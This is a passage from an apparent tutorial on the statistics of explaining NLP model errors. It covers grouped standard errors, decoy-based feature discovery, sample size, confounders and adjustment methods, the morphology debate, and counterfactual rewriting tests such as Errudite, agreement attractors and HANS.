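Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar s$ is the overall average. The added part is positive if a model tends to get questions in the same group all right or all wrong. For Anthropic's models on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions were only as informative as about 1,030 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was 1.10.

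The effect of grouping on a lift also depends on how the feature is distributed across documents. If passives are spread evenly, hard documents raise the error rates of both passive and active sentences. The problem is worst when a few documents contain most of the passives. If grouping tripled the standard deviation in that case, as it did for DROP, the 40 errors on passives in the earlier table would be 1.7 standard deviations above the average instead of more than five. The chance of a count that high would rise from one in a million to about 4%.

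One remedy is to resample whole documents in a bootstrap and recalculate the lift each time, and *evalci* provides this kind of resampling. Another is to shuffle errors only within each document, which removes differences in difficulty between documents. This shuffling doesn't work for a feature that is the same throughout a document, such as its genre.

### Shuffled decoys and a holdout set

Repantis and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a procedure called JANUS. It starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no features, which the analyst must choose without looking at the errors in the data. It then proceeds as follows:

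1. Divide the examples at random into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. Calculate the lift of each of the $L$ features on the discovery set.
3. Create $K$ *decoys*. For each decoy, pick one of the features at random and shuffle its yes and no labels among the examples, so that any lift it has is due to chance.
4. Choose a threshold for the size of the lift, using the formula below, and keep the features that reach it.
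5. Calculate the lift of these features on the holdout set. Confirm a feature if the lift has the same direction there and is at least 10 points, with enough examples on both sides.

For a threshold $\tau$, let $R$ be the number of features and $D$ the number of decoys that reach it. The estimated share of false findings is

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))}$$

JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less. With 10 features and 200 decoys, each decoy that reaches the threshold adds 0.05 expected false findings. If ten decoys and six features reach it, the estimate is 0.5 false findings out of six, or 8.3%, and all six features go on to the holdout check.

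Repantis and colleagues first tried this on the 160 questions about codes hidden in linked tables, which they had designed so that long chains of lookups would be hard. They varied five properties of the questions and also included five combinations of them. JANUS confirmed six of the ten features:

| Feature | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Discovery lift | Holdout lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
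| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain and indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question and confusable rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain and confusable rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain and tables as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the end of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The list amounts to two findings, since the first five features all involve long chains. The published error rates also show that some of the combinations are misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 62.5% of the long-chain questions with confusable rows wrong, compared with 67.5% of the other long-chain questions. It got 57.5% of the long-chain questions wrong when the table was written as running text, and 72.5% when it wasn't. Both properties went with fewer errors on long-chain questions, and JANUS confirmed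 the combinations as signs of more errors only because they contained the long chain.

Repantis and colleagues repeated the analysis with 200 random divisions of the same answers. JANUS confirmed the main finding, the long chain, in all 200 divisions, the position of the rows in 144, and the combination of three properties in 132.

Repantis and colleagues then applied JANUS to samples from two public benchmarks. MuSiQue's questions require facts from several paragraphs, and the model got 66 of 150 wrong. LongBench v2's questions are about long documents, and the model got 59 of 115 wrong. The researchers tested 7 features on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, such as question length and the distance between the relevant paragraphs. No feature passed even the discovery step.

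The groups that SliceLine found in the same answers had error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue, where the overall rate was 44%, and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2, where it was 51%. The group with the highest rate was defined by three conditions, which can be chosen from 41 features or their opposites in about 85,000 ways. A random group of 14 LongBench questions has roughly a one in 1,500 chance of containing at least 13 errors (93%), so a search through that many combinations should find groups like this even if the features are unrelated to errors.

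This doesn't prove that SliceLine's groups are false, because JANUS never tested those combinations. To find out, someone would have to apply SliceLine's rules to new questions from the same benchmarks.

### False alarms and missed patterns

JANUS has no guaranteed false discovery rate, so Repantis and colleagues measured how often it reports chance patterns. They shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so any pattern that remained was due to chance, and compared JANUS with Benjamini–Hochberg at $q = 10\%$ followed by the same holdout check. In separate simulations with the same sample sizes, they built in one feature that raised the error rate and counted how often JANUS confirmed it.

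| | Any false pattern: JANUS | Any false pattern: Benjamini–Hochberg | JANUS finds a true 10-point lift | Lift that JANUS finds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 3.3% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 46–47 points |

The LongBench result is worst because 100 decoys are too few for 41 features. If a feature has a larger lift than every decoy, the estimated share of false findings is zero, and the feature passes. But when no feature has a real link to errors, all 141 lifts are random, and the largest belongs to a feature 29% of the time. In the simulation, JANUS passed at least one feature to the holdout check in 23% of cases. This is lower than 29% probably because the features overlap. With 1,000 decoys instead of 100, the share of runs that ended in a confirmed false pattern fell from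 8.4% to 3.7%.

The decoys were also unnecessary. Benjamini–Hochberg at $q = 10\%$ selected the same six features on the linked tables and none on the public benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues don't claim that JANUS is better. For yes-or-no features, the exact test gives the p-values directly, so an analyst can use it with Benjamini–Hochberg and keep the holdout check.

Even so, a threshold of 10% is lenient. Only four of the ten features on the linked tables had a p-value of 0.05 or less in the discovery set. Benjamini–Hochberg selected six because its p-value limit at rank six is $0.10 \times 6/10$, or 0.06. At $q = 5\%$, it selected only two, and max-T selected three.

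A test's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and here it was very low. In the LongBench setting, JANUS had a 1.5% chance of confirming a true 10-point lift and an 8.5% chance of confirming a false pattern when no real one existed. A confirmed pattern of moderate size from such a small test could therefore easily be false. The lack of confirmed patterns in the public benchmarks is also weak evidence that none exist, because differences of 10 or 20 points could well exist and go undetected.

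### How many texts a claim needs

The number of texts needed to detect a lift of $\delta$ is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{z^2}{\delta^2}\left[\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{\pi} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{1-\pi}\right]$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the error rates with and without the feature, and $\pi$ is the share of texts that have it. For an 80% chance of success, $z^2$ is 7.8 for a single test at the 5% level and 16.4 for 38 tests with a Bonferroni correction. The table assumes an error rate of 10% without the feature:

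| True lift | Texts with the feature | Texts needed, one feature | Texts needed, 38 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | 720 | 1,500 |
| 10 points | 5% | 2,600 | 5,400 |
| 5 points | 20% | 2,400 | 4,900 |
| 5 points | 5% | 8,300 | 17,400 |

Testing 38 features instead of one only doubles the number of texts needed. Rarity increases that number more, because the error rate on texts with the feature is hard to measure when there are few of them. Explanations based on rare inflections or constructions are therefore harder to test. An analyst who suspects one in advance can test it much more effectively by collecting extra texts that contain it.

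The public benchmark samples were much smaller than this. In the LongBench simulation, where each feature appeared in half the examples and the baseline error rate was 40%, an analyst would need about 1,600 examples in the discovery set to find a 10-point lift among 41 features. Repantis and colleagues had 55. Such small samples are common, and *evalci* cites a 2020 finding that standard test sets are too small to reliably detect many of the differences that papers report as significant.

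JANUS requires an observed lift of at least 10 points on its holdout set, so a true lift of exactly 10 points would pass only about half the time, however many examples the set contained. A true lift of 15 points would need about 280 holdout examples to pass 80% of the time. An analyst who wants to report smaller effects has to set a lower minimum in advance.

The table also assumes that the texts are independent and that the features are measured correctly. If grouping triples the standard error, the analyst needs nine times as many texts. The tagging mistakes in the earlier example, which shrank a lift from 12.5 points to 9.4, would raise the number of texts needed by about three quarters.

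A reasonable minimum is therefore about 1,500 independent texts to find a single 10-point lift in a fifth of the texts when searching 38 features, and another 700 to check it. A few dozen texts are enough only for effects as large as that of the long lookup chains.

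## When the feature is real but is not the reason

A feature can pass every test so far and still have nothing to do with why the model fails. Suppose we test a model on 1,000 short texts and 1,000 long ones. It gets 10% of the short texts and 30% of the long texts wrong, and within each group a passive makes no difference. But passives are more common in the long texts:

| | With passive | Errors | Error rate | Without passive | Errors | Error rate |
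|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts | 100 | 10 | 10% | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Long texts | 400 | 120 | 30% | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| All texts | 500 | 130 | 26% | 1,500 | 270 | 18% |

The lift is 8 points. If we shuffled the 400 errors among all 2,000 texts, about 100 would fall on the texts with passives, with a standard deviation of 7.7. The actual number is 130, which is 3.9 standard deviations higher, and only about one shuffle in 10,000 would give a difference as large. The result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 38 features. A holdout set from the same collection would show the same 8-point lift, and ten times as much data would put the result 12 standard deviations from chance.

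No significance test catches this problem, because there is no false alarm to catch. Passives and errors really do go together in this collection. They do so because 80% of the texts with a passive are long, compared with 40% of the others, and long texts have an error rate 20 points higher:

$$\text{lift} = (0.8 - 0.4) \times (0.30 - 0.10) = 0.08$$

The same formula works for any yes-or-no confounder when the feature itself has no effect. The lift is how much more common the confounder is in texts with the feature, multiplied by how much the confounder raises the error rate. Neither factor can be larger than 1, so each must be at least as large as the lift. Two factors of about 28 points each are enough to produce a lift of 8 points, and many properties of a text could have factors that large. Large lifts are much harder to explain away. For the long lookup chains, which have a lift of 57.5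 points, both factors would have to be at least 57.5 points.

The passive would still help predict errors on similar texts, though length would predict them better. On a new collection of only long texts, the passive would be useless.

### Length and the kind of task

The link between length and errors can also be misleading, though length is the obvious explanation. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. They had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answer six paraphrases of each question, and called a question risky if an automatic score marked at least four of the answers as hallucinated.

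Longer questions were less risky overall, with a rank correlation of −0.27 between length and risk. But among open-ended questions, risk rose with length. When the model only had to find the answer in a passage, risk stayed low at any length. The overall trend probably arose because long questions were more common in easier tasks. Someone who padded an open-ended question because of this trend might well get a worse answer.

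With this much data, statistical significance is almost uninformative. Watson and colleagues correlated 21 features with risk, and 20 of the correlations were significant, including one of −0.013 for the use of specialist language.

### The gold class

Texts with different correct answers usually differ in their language. Suppose a sentiment classifier misclassifies 5% of 500 positive reviews and 25% of 500 negative ones. Negations occur in 20% of the positive reviews and 60% of the negative ones, but don't affect the error rate within either class. The overall error rate is 20% for reviews with a negation and 11.7% for those without. The model leans towards answering "positive", but an analyst would report that it has trouble with negation.

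This seems to have happened in a chest X-ray experiment that Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) report in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*. They trained a classifier to detect abnormal findings, deliberately corrupted some of its training labels, and then searched the accompanying text for words associated with its errors. When they treated all the test images as one group, the search returned only the word "normal". Many of the errors were on patients without a finding, so the word probably described that class rather than the fault they had introduced.

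Splitting results by gold answer can also help find the real cause of the errors. An analyst who split BERT's results on the passive entailment pairs this way would have seen at once that BERT gave every pair the same answer.

### Genre and training data

Genre affects vocabulary, sentence length and grammar at once, so a model that does badly on legal documents will appear to have trouble with many features of legal prose. The cause may also be the model's training data.

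Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, found a clear case in speeches from the European Parliament. They measured how many bits a language model needs to encode a sentence. The worse the model predicts the words, the more bits it needs. In eight languages, sentences originally spoken in that language needed 2.7% (±2.3%) more bits than translated ones. This fitted a common belief that translators simplify.

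But the models had been trained mostly on translations, which made translated text easier for them to predict. When Mielke and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of translated and original text, the difference nearly disappeared (−0.4% ± 2.2%). Tagging the test sentences more thoroughly could not have revealed this confounder, because it was in the training data.

### Features that travel together

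Watson and colleagues found that risk correlated negatively with question length and number of clauses (−0.27 each), dependency depth (−0.20) and parse tree height (−0.15). These may be a single finding, because longer questions also tend to have more clauses and deeper trees.

Watson and colleagues also put all the features into one regression, which estimates how risk changes with one feature when the others stay the same. Four features were significant both times but changed direction:

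| Feature | Correlation with risk | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the parse tree | −0.149 | +0.011 |
| Contextual constraints in the question | −0.081 | +0.044 |
| Mismatch between question and task | +0.153 | −0.064 |
| Subjectivity | +0.044 | −0.168 |

The regression may be wrong. Its coefficient for the mismatch feature is negative, but Watson and colleagues describe the feature as raising risk, and they report that it still did when they refitted their model leaving out one dataset at a time. The regression included only the features, while their fuller model also included the dataset and the kind of task, so the sign may depend on what else is in the model.

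Sometimes the real cause isn't on the list of features, and a feature that often occurs with it appears instead. Liu and colleagues had corrupted the labels only for X-rays taken from the front. When they searched within error slices, the word "portable" came up consistently, because portable machines usually take X-rays from the front. A hospital that believed this explanation might have replaced its machines, even though the fault was in the training labels.

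### Wrong gold labels

If the gold label is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error. Hedderich and colleagues traced the error pattern "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" to unlabeled Bible passages in OntoNotes. Each time their name finder correctly found "Samuel" in such a passage, the answer counted as a false alarm, so a better program that found more of the names would have had more errors counted against it.

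The problem was easy to spot from the words, because anyone who sees these three names together will think of the Bible. An analyst with only a list of grammatical features might instead have attributed the errors to reported speech or the past tense, which are common in biblical stories. That explanation would have passed a permutation test and a holdout check.

Wrong labels don't have to be common to dominate a model's errors. Suppose 2% of the labels in a dataset with two classes are wrong, and the model judges the texts correctly at the same rate whether or not their labels are right:

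| Texts the model judges correctly | Share of its "errors" that are really wrong labels |
|---|---|
| 90% | 16% |
| 96% | 33% |
| 99% | 67% |

As a model improves, wrong labels account for a larger share of its apparent errors. *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers* (de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues, 2024) reports incorrect labels at a rate of up to 33%, but it examined only reviews that all five of its BERT-based sentiment classifiers got wrong. Four people judged each of 60 such reviews from each of three datasets. Most of the judges blamed the label for 33% of the Amazon product reviews, and for 16.7% and 6.7% of the reviews in two sets of film reviews. These were the hardest errors, so the share of wrong labels in the full datasets could be far lower.

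The judges also knew which label came from the dataset and which from the model, which may have influenced them. For the Amazon reviews, a "wrong" label meant that the customer's star rating didn't match the text, not that someone had misread it, because de Andrade and colleagues had derived the labels from the ratings. For example, "Rope completely broke off after a couple of months" counted as positive because the customer had given the product at least four stars.

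Mismatches like this are probably more common in some kinds of language than in others. A customer who likes a product but mentions a flaw may well give it four stars, and such reviews often contain a "but". An analyst could then find that contrasts are over-represented among the errors even if the model handles every contrast correctly.

De Andrade and colleagues did attribute some of the remaining errors to linguistic features. Among the Amazon reviews that the judges thought the model should have understood, they attributed 54.6% of the errors to comparisons and contrasts, which would fit 6 of 11 reviews. They did not count comparisons and contrasts in the reviews that the classifiers got right, so we don't know whether these features were over-represented among the errors.

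An analyst can check the labels by having people relabel a sample without seeing the old label or the model's answer. The sample should include cases scored as correct as well as errors. If people recheck only the errors, they can correct labels in the model's favor but will never find a text where the model and the label are wrong in the same way.

### What to compare an error slice with

A feature of an error slice may describe only the slice's topic. For example, Otey and colleagues clustered offensive English comments, and the clusters mostly corresponded to the group that the comments were about. Comments about a religion differ from other comments in many ways, whether or not the model gets them wrong.

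Suppose a slice contains 100 comments about religion, and the model gets 60 of them wrong. Half the comments contain a quantifier, as in "all Christians", compared with 20% of the 900 comments outside the slice:

| | Comments | With a quantifier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the slice | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Correct cases in the slice | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Outside the slice | 900 | 180 | 20% |

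Hua and colleagues compare cases inside a slice with cases outside it. By that comparison, quantifiers are almost seven standard deviations above chance and would count as an explanation. But within the slice, quantifiers are equally common in the errors and the correct cases. People who write about religion use more quantifiers, and the model does equally well with and without them.

If every text in the slice contains a quantifier, comparing errors with correct cases within the slice can't show whether quantifiers cause the errors. Quantifiers would appear in 100% of both groups, even if they caused all the errors. The analyst would then need comments about religion without a quantifier, which would have to come from outside the slice.

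The way a program forms its slices can also distort the comparison. Edisa uses each text's error as well as its embedding, so a wrongly classified text can be placed in an error slice even if it is less similar to the other texts there than a correctly classified text would have to be. The two groups may then differ in language only because the program required different degrees of similarity.

Liu and colleagues chose a different comparison group. They compare an error slice with a reference slice of correctly classified X-rays *from the same class*, so that words typical of a diagnosis don't pass for explanations. Each word $t$ gets a score:

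$$DS(t) = \mu_{\text{err}}(t) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(t)$$

Here $\mu$ is the word's average TF-IDF in each slice. TF-IDF is high when a word is frequent in one document but rare in the others. In one test, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on very few side views of patients with an enlarged heart, and "lateral" was the most distinctive word. In another, "tube" and "line" correctly pointed to medical devices in the picture.

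Both words were close to the planted cause. "Portable" shows that comparing errors with correct cases of the same class isn't always enough, since the X-rays can still differ in other ways. For offensive comments, correct cases of the same class would still cover other topics. It would be better to use cases that also share the topic, though a small slice may not contain many.

Different programs can give different explanations for the same group of errors. For one group of errors on photos of celebrities, one program gave "native" and Domino gave "man". *CB-SLICE* calls both incorrect and warns that such explanations can mislead people who try to fix the model.

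### Stratification, matching and regression

If an analyst has measured a confounder, there are three common ways to adjust for it. *Stratification* divides the texts into groups with the same value of the confounder, calculates the lift in each group and averages the results:

$$\text{adjusted lift} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\bigl(p_{1g} - p_{0g}\bigr)$$

Here $n_g$ of the $n$ texts are in group $g$, and $p_{1g}$ and $p_{0g}$ are the error rates in that group with and without the feature. In the passive example, the difference is zero in both groups, so the adjusted lift is zero. A permutation test can also adjust for length by shuffling errors only among texts of similar length. The short passives would then get 10 errors on average and the long ones 120, for a total of 130, which equals the observed number.

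Stratification is easy to check, but each added confounder leaves fewer texts in each group. Five yes-or-no confounders make 32 groups, and some of those will have no passives or no errors.

*Matching* pairs each text that has the feature with a similar one that doesn't. For our 500 passives, we would pick 100 short and 400 long texts without a passive. We would expect 130 errors among these 500 partners, the same as among the passives. When there are too many confounders to match on each one, analysts often use a *propensity score*, the estimated probability that a text has the feature given everything else they know about it.

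Matching can show when there are too few similar questions to compare. Watson and colleagues calculated propensity scores for their features and found enough similar questions with and without two of them, vagueness and complex clauses. They found too little overlap for two others, whether a question had an answer and whether its purpose was clear. Having an answer and having a clear purpose were both strongly associated with lower risk, but Watson and colleagues did not treat them as causes.

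*Regression* fits one equation to all the texts. For the passive example, a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of an error, gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.20 + 0 \times \text{passive} + 1.35 \times \text{long}$$

The coefficient for the passive is zero, as it should be. Regression can handle dozens of features at once, but it returns a coefficient even when there is little or no overlap, by assuming that the pattern continues where there are no data. The result also depends on the form of the equation. Watson and colleagues used a single coefficient for length, and it came out negative, even though longer questions were riskier in open-ended tasks. The equation would need a separate coefficient for length in each kind of task, not just a separate average risk.

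### What adjustment misses

All three methods adjust only for confounders the analyst has measured. Watson and colleagues suggest that, when questions are otherwise comparable, making them more specific and simplifying their clauses is the clearest way to reduce risk. But they could compare questions only on the features they had measured, which did not include how widely known the answer is. If vague questions tend to ask about more obscure facts, the model might do badly on them for that reason, and rewording them might not help much.

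Adjusting for a badly measured confounder is only a little better than not adjusting for it. Suppose that, in the passive example, 20% of the short texts are misclassified as long and 20% of the long texts as short. In the "short" group, the error rate is 20% for passives and 12.9% for the other texts. In the "long" group, the rates are 28.8% and 24.5%. The lift after adjusting for length is 5.7 points, which is still more than two thirds of the false effect. Features from taggers and parsers often have error rates of this size, so claims that an effect remains "after controlling for" such a feature deserve some suspicion.

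Adjustment can also remove a real effect. A passive with a "by" phrase is longer than the active version. For example, "the panther was punched by the tiger" has two more words than "the tiger punched the panther". Suppose the passives made the texts in our example long, and the extra length caused the errors. Passives would then be a cause of the errors, and a writer who avoided them would get better results. But the numbers in the table could be the same, and adjusting for length would again reduce the lift to zero.

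Statisticians call a variable on the path from cause to effect a *mediator*. An analyst cannot distinguish a mediator from a confounder using the data table alone, and has to know whether the variable comes before or after the cause. Length is often both, because writers use more passives in some long documents and each passive also adds a few words. Watson and colleagues adjust for length and the number of clauses when they estimate the effect of complex clauses. Their estimate therefore applies to a question whose clauses become more complex while its length and number of clauses stay the same, which is hard to imagine in practice.

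### Does inflection make a language harder?

Since 2018, these problems have sustained a dispute about *inflection*, the changes in word form that mark tense, number, case and so on. Researchers in this dispute compare whole languages and measure how well a model predicts text, rather than how often it gives a wrong answer.

Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018), in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, trained small models on the same parliamentary speeches in 21 European languages, so topic could not be a confounder. They counted the kinds of inflected form in each language, from 6 in English to 198 in Finnish, and compared this with the number of bits a model needed to encode the speeches. The rank correlation was 0.59. When they replaced every word with its dictionary form, the correlation fell to −0.13. Finnish needed 24% more bits than English with the original words,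 but 5% fewer with the dictionary forms.

Cotterell and colleagues concluded that inflection was a cause of the difference. Removing the inflectional endings from the texts gave much better evidence for this than the correlation alone. But it also removed information and left fewer different words to learn, so they could not tell whether the models handled inflection badly or the inflected texts contained more to predict.

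A year later, Mielke and colleagues, who included most of the same researchers, failed to reproduce the correlation. They extended the study to 69 languages by adding translations of the Bible, but they had no counts of inflected forms for most of the new languages. The failure came from retesting the original 21 languages with better models. The correlation fell to about 0.1, and Finnish became much easier to model. With only 21 languages, though, a correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.5, so this is weak evidence against an effect.

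In the Bible translations, the best predictor was the number of different words in the training text, at least for models that read text in pieces of words. Inflection may still matter, with vocabulary as a mediator, because inflection creates different words, such as "talk", "talks" and "talking". In the parliamentary speeches, vocabulary and inflection had a correlation of 0.69, and Mielke and colleagues acknowledge that the original claim could still be true.

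*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compares two types of language. *Agglutinative* languages such as Turkish add a separate ending for each piece of grammar, while *fusional* languages tend to pack several pieces into one ending. Models did worse on agglutinative languages, and the gap remained in 1,989 models for 252 languages after a regression accounted for model size, language family and the number of *tokens* in the training data. Tokens are the pieces that a program called a tokenizer splits text into before a model reads it.

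Misplaced cuts between tokens don't seem to explain the performance gap, because tokenizers cut words at the boundary between a stem and its ending more often in agglutinative languages (66% of the time, compared with 53%). Agglutinative texts needed 3.5% more tokens, but the number of tokens didn't predict how well a model did. How evenly a tokenizer used its vocabulary explained only a small part of the gap.

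The most promising explanation was the amount of training data. Some languages need several times as many bytes as English for the same content, partly because of their writing systems, so the same amount of data may contain less information in those languages. Arnett and Bergen then tested models whose training data had been scaled up to compensate. The average *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones. The difference was not significant (p = 0.077), so they concluded that data size, not the type of language, explained the gap. If they are right, the earlier regression had adjusted for a poor measure of the confounder, as we did with the misjudged text lengths.

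Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, object that the scaled models also differed from the earlier ones in their languages, tokenizers and vocabulary size, any of which could have narrowed the gap. Only three languages appeared in all of Arnett and Bergen's tests of the three explanations. A p-value of 0.077 also doesn't show that the gap is gone, and one would have to test the change in the gap directly to show that scaling reduced it. Poelman and colleagues propose training two models for each language with the same tokenizer and design, one on the ordinary amount of text and one on the scaled amount.

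Poelman and colleagues also question whether data size is a confounder at all. They argue that a writing system reflects the structure of its language, and agglutinative words are longer. If a language needs more bytes because of its morphology, scaling up its data compensates for an effect of morphology and doesn't rule one out. If it needs more bytes because its script uses three bytes per character, the extra data corrects a measurement problem. Both probably happen, and comparing only languages that share a script would help to separate them.

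*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that morphology has a much weaker link to performance once researchers control for tokenization and the amount of data. It recommends studying how morphology interacts with these factors, because the same property of a language can seem to harm performance with one tokenizer or training budget and seem to matter little with another.

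## Changing the text to see whether the feature matters

Statistical adjustment only works for measured confounders. A more direct way to find out whether passives cause errors is to rewrite the passive sentences in the active, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. Each text is then compared with a version of itself that has the same topic and source.

Suppose we do this with the 200 passives in the earlier table, 40 of which the model got wrong, and get these made-up results:

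| | Right after rewriting | Wrong after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Right before (160) | 154 | 6 |
| Wrong before (40) | 18 | 22 |

The error rate falls from 20% to 14%. If the rewriting had no systematic effect, each changed prediction would be equally likely to become right or wrong, and a split as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only about 2% of the time. So the passive probably causes some errors, but the net reduction is 12 errors, about half the excess of 25 estimated from the counts.

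The correct cases need rewriting as well as the errors. An edit to an error can only fix it or leave it wrong, so even a meaningless edit looks helpful if it randomly changes some of the model's answers. Someone who rewrote only the 40 errors would report that 45% of them were fixed and would miss the six new errors among the cases the model originally got right.

BERT would probably still make its errors on passive entailment pairs if the passive sentences were rewritten in the active, for example by changing "The senators were helped by the managers" to "The managers helped the senators". It did just as badly on active pairs in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object. If the errors remained, the passive would not explain them, even though it was over-represented among them.

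### Errudite: define the group, then rewrite it

*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that rewrites whole groups of errors by rule. An analyst first defines a group with a query, such as "questions longer than 20 tokens" rather than "long questions". Queries can refer to parts of speech, names, the gold answer and the model's answer.

The precision matters because people interpret the same description very differently. Wu and colleagues asked ten people who had built question-answering models to recreate an error category from an earlier paper, "imprecise answer boundaries". They rated the accuracy of their own versions at 4.8 out of 5 on average, but the groups they defined covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors.

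The model in these tests was BiDAF, a 2016 program that answers a question by picking out words from a Wikipedia paragraph. Four of the ten participants suspected that distractors misled it, for example by leading it to pick the wrong person when a question asked for a person. A query found 192 such errors, 5.7% of the total. But the presence of distractors made little difference to BiDAF's accuracy on average. It was right on 80% of all questions whose answer was a name, date or similar item, and on 79% of those where the paragraph contained other items of the same type.

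Wu and colleagues then used a rule to replace each wrong answer in the paragraph with the symbol "#". BiDAF switched to the right answer in 91 cases (48%) and to a different wrong one in 56 (29%). In the other 45 (23%), it picked the same place as before, even though it now contained a meaningless symbol. They conclude that distractors confused the model in many of these cases. However, the rule removes the model's first choice, and its second choice may be right whatever caused the original mistake. A useful comparison would be to delete wrong answers of a different type and see how often that helps.

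In another case, rewriting the text weakened an explanation. BiDAF treated "1641-1679" as a single token, so when asked what year John Mayow died, it could not answer "1679" alone. A query for answers that contained the right characters but shared no whole token with the gold answer found 26 errors. The explanation looks perfect by this count only because the query can match nothing but errors.

Wu and colleagues then put spaces around the dashes. The rule could change 13 of the 26 texts:

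| Result after adding spaces | Cases |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 4 |
| Same answer as before, with spaces in it | 5 |
| A different wrong answer | 4 |

Bad tokenization had made a correct answer impossible in these 13 cases, but removing this obstacle fixed only four. In the other nine, BiDAF still failed to pick the right year once it could. A developer who relied on the count would have expected to fix up to 26 errors. The other 13 of those errors remain untested because their tokens had run together for other reasons, as in "1987,[citation needed]".

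### Subject-verb agreement

Researchers can also build test sentences from scratch. A *minimal pair* is two sentences that differ in only one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the ungrammatical "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". Linguists call "cabinet" an *attractor* because it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

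Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested whether attractors explain agreement errors. They trained a small LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence word by word, to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They then tested it on about 1.2 million sentences from Wikipedia:

| Sentences | Error rate |
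|---|---|
| All | 0.83% |
| Last noun before the verb has the same number as the subject | 0.7% (singular subject), 1.4% (plural) |
| Last noun before the verb is an attractor | 6.5% (singular subject), 5.4% (plural) |
| One attractor, no relative clause | 3.2% |
| One attractor, relative clause with a word like "that" | 9.9% |
| One attractor, relative clause without such a word | 25% |
| Four attractors | 17.6% |

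When no noun came between the subject and the verb, accuracy hardly fell even when they were 15 words apart. Someone searching with the 38-feature list would probably have blamed long-distance dependencies, since attractors put more words between the subject and the verb.

Most of these figures compare different natural sentences, so other differences between the sentences could also affect the results. Linzen and colleagues therefore also built 80 sentence openings in which a single word determined whether the next verb should be singular or plural. The verb should be plural after "The toys of the boy" but singular after "The toys that the boy". The network got all 40 openings with "of" right and 37 of the 40 with "that".

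Networks trained only to predict the next word did much worse. A small one had an error rate of 6.78% overall, and a very large one from Google had an error rate of 28.5% on sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement and that models needed direct training on grammar.

Results from later models overturned that conclusion. According to the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), BERT was nearly perfect on the same task, and its accuracy did not drop noticeably when a sentence contained several attractors. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that language models handle the simplest cases easily but still seem to struggle with complex structures that are also hard for people.

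Attractors can also influence a model without causing an error. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) uses eight versions of each sentence, varying the number of the subject, the number of the noun between the subject and the verb, and whether the verb is correct. With a singular subject, a plural noun in between lowered the wrong verb's surprisal by 2.4 bits in recent models, making that verb about five times as probable. The study found no evidence of an effect in grammatical sentences. An error rate will not show the attractor's influence if the correct verb is still more probable.

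*Templates*, sentence frames with slots for words, make it easy to produce many such tests. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) fills the frame "The [adjective] [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" with zero to three attractors and draws 700 pairs for each number of attractors. It then replaces the subject with the invented noun "wug" or "wugs". Because "wugs" rarely or never appears next to a particular verb in the training data, a model can't rely on the two words having occurred together.

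### HANS: three shortcuts and 30 templates

The word-overlap pairs on which BERT failed belong to a larger test called HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built to detect three shortcuts. Each shortcut has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. The accuracies below are averages over five templates:

| Shortcut: the first sentence entails… | Example where this is wrong | BERT when the shortcut is right | BERT when it is wrong |
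|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete phrase in its parse tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 100% | 16% |

If BERT failed only because the sentences were hard, we would expect errors on both the entailment pairs and the non-entailment pairs, since both contain constructions such as passives, relative clauses and conjunctions. But almost all of BERT's errors are on one of the two kinds. Paid online workers made errors about equally often on both, getting 75% of the entailment pairs and 77% of the others right. Three linguists got 97% right overall.

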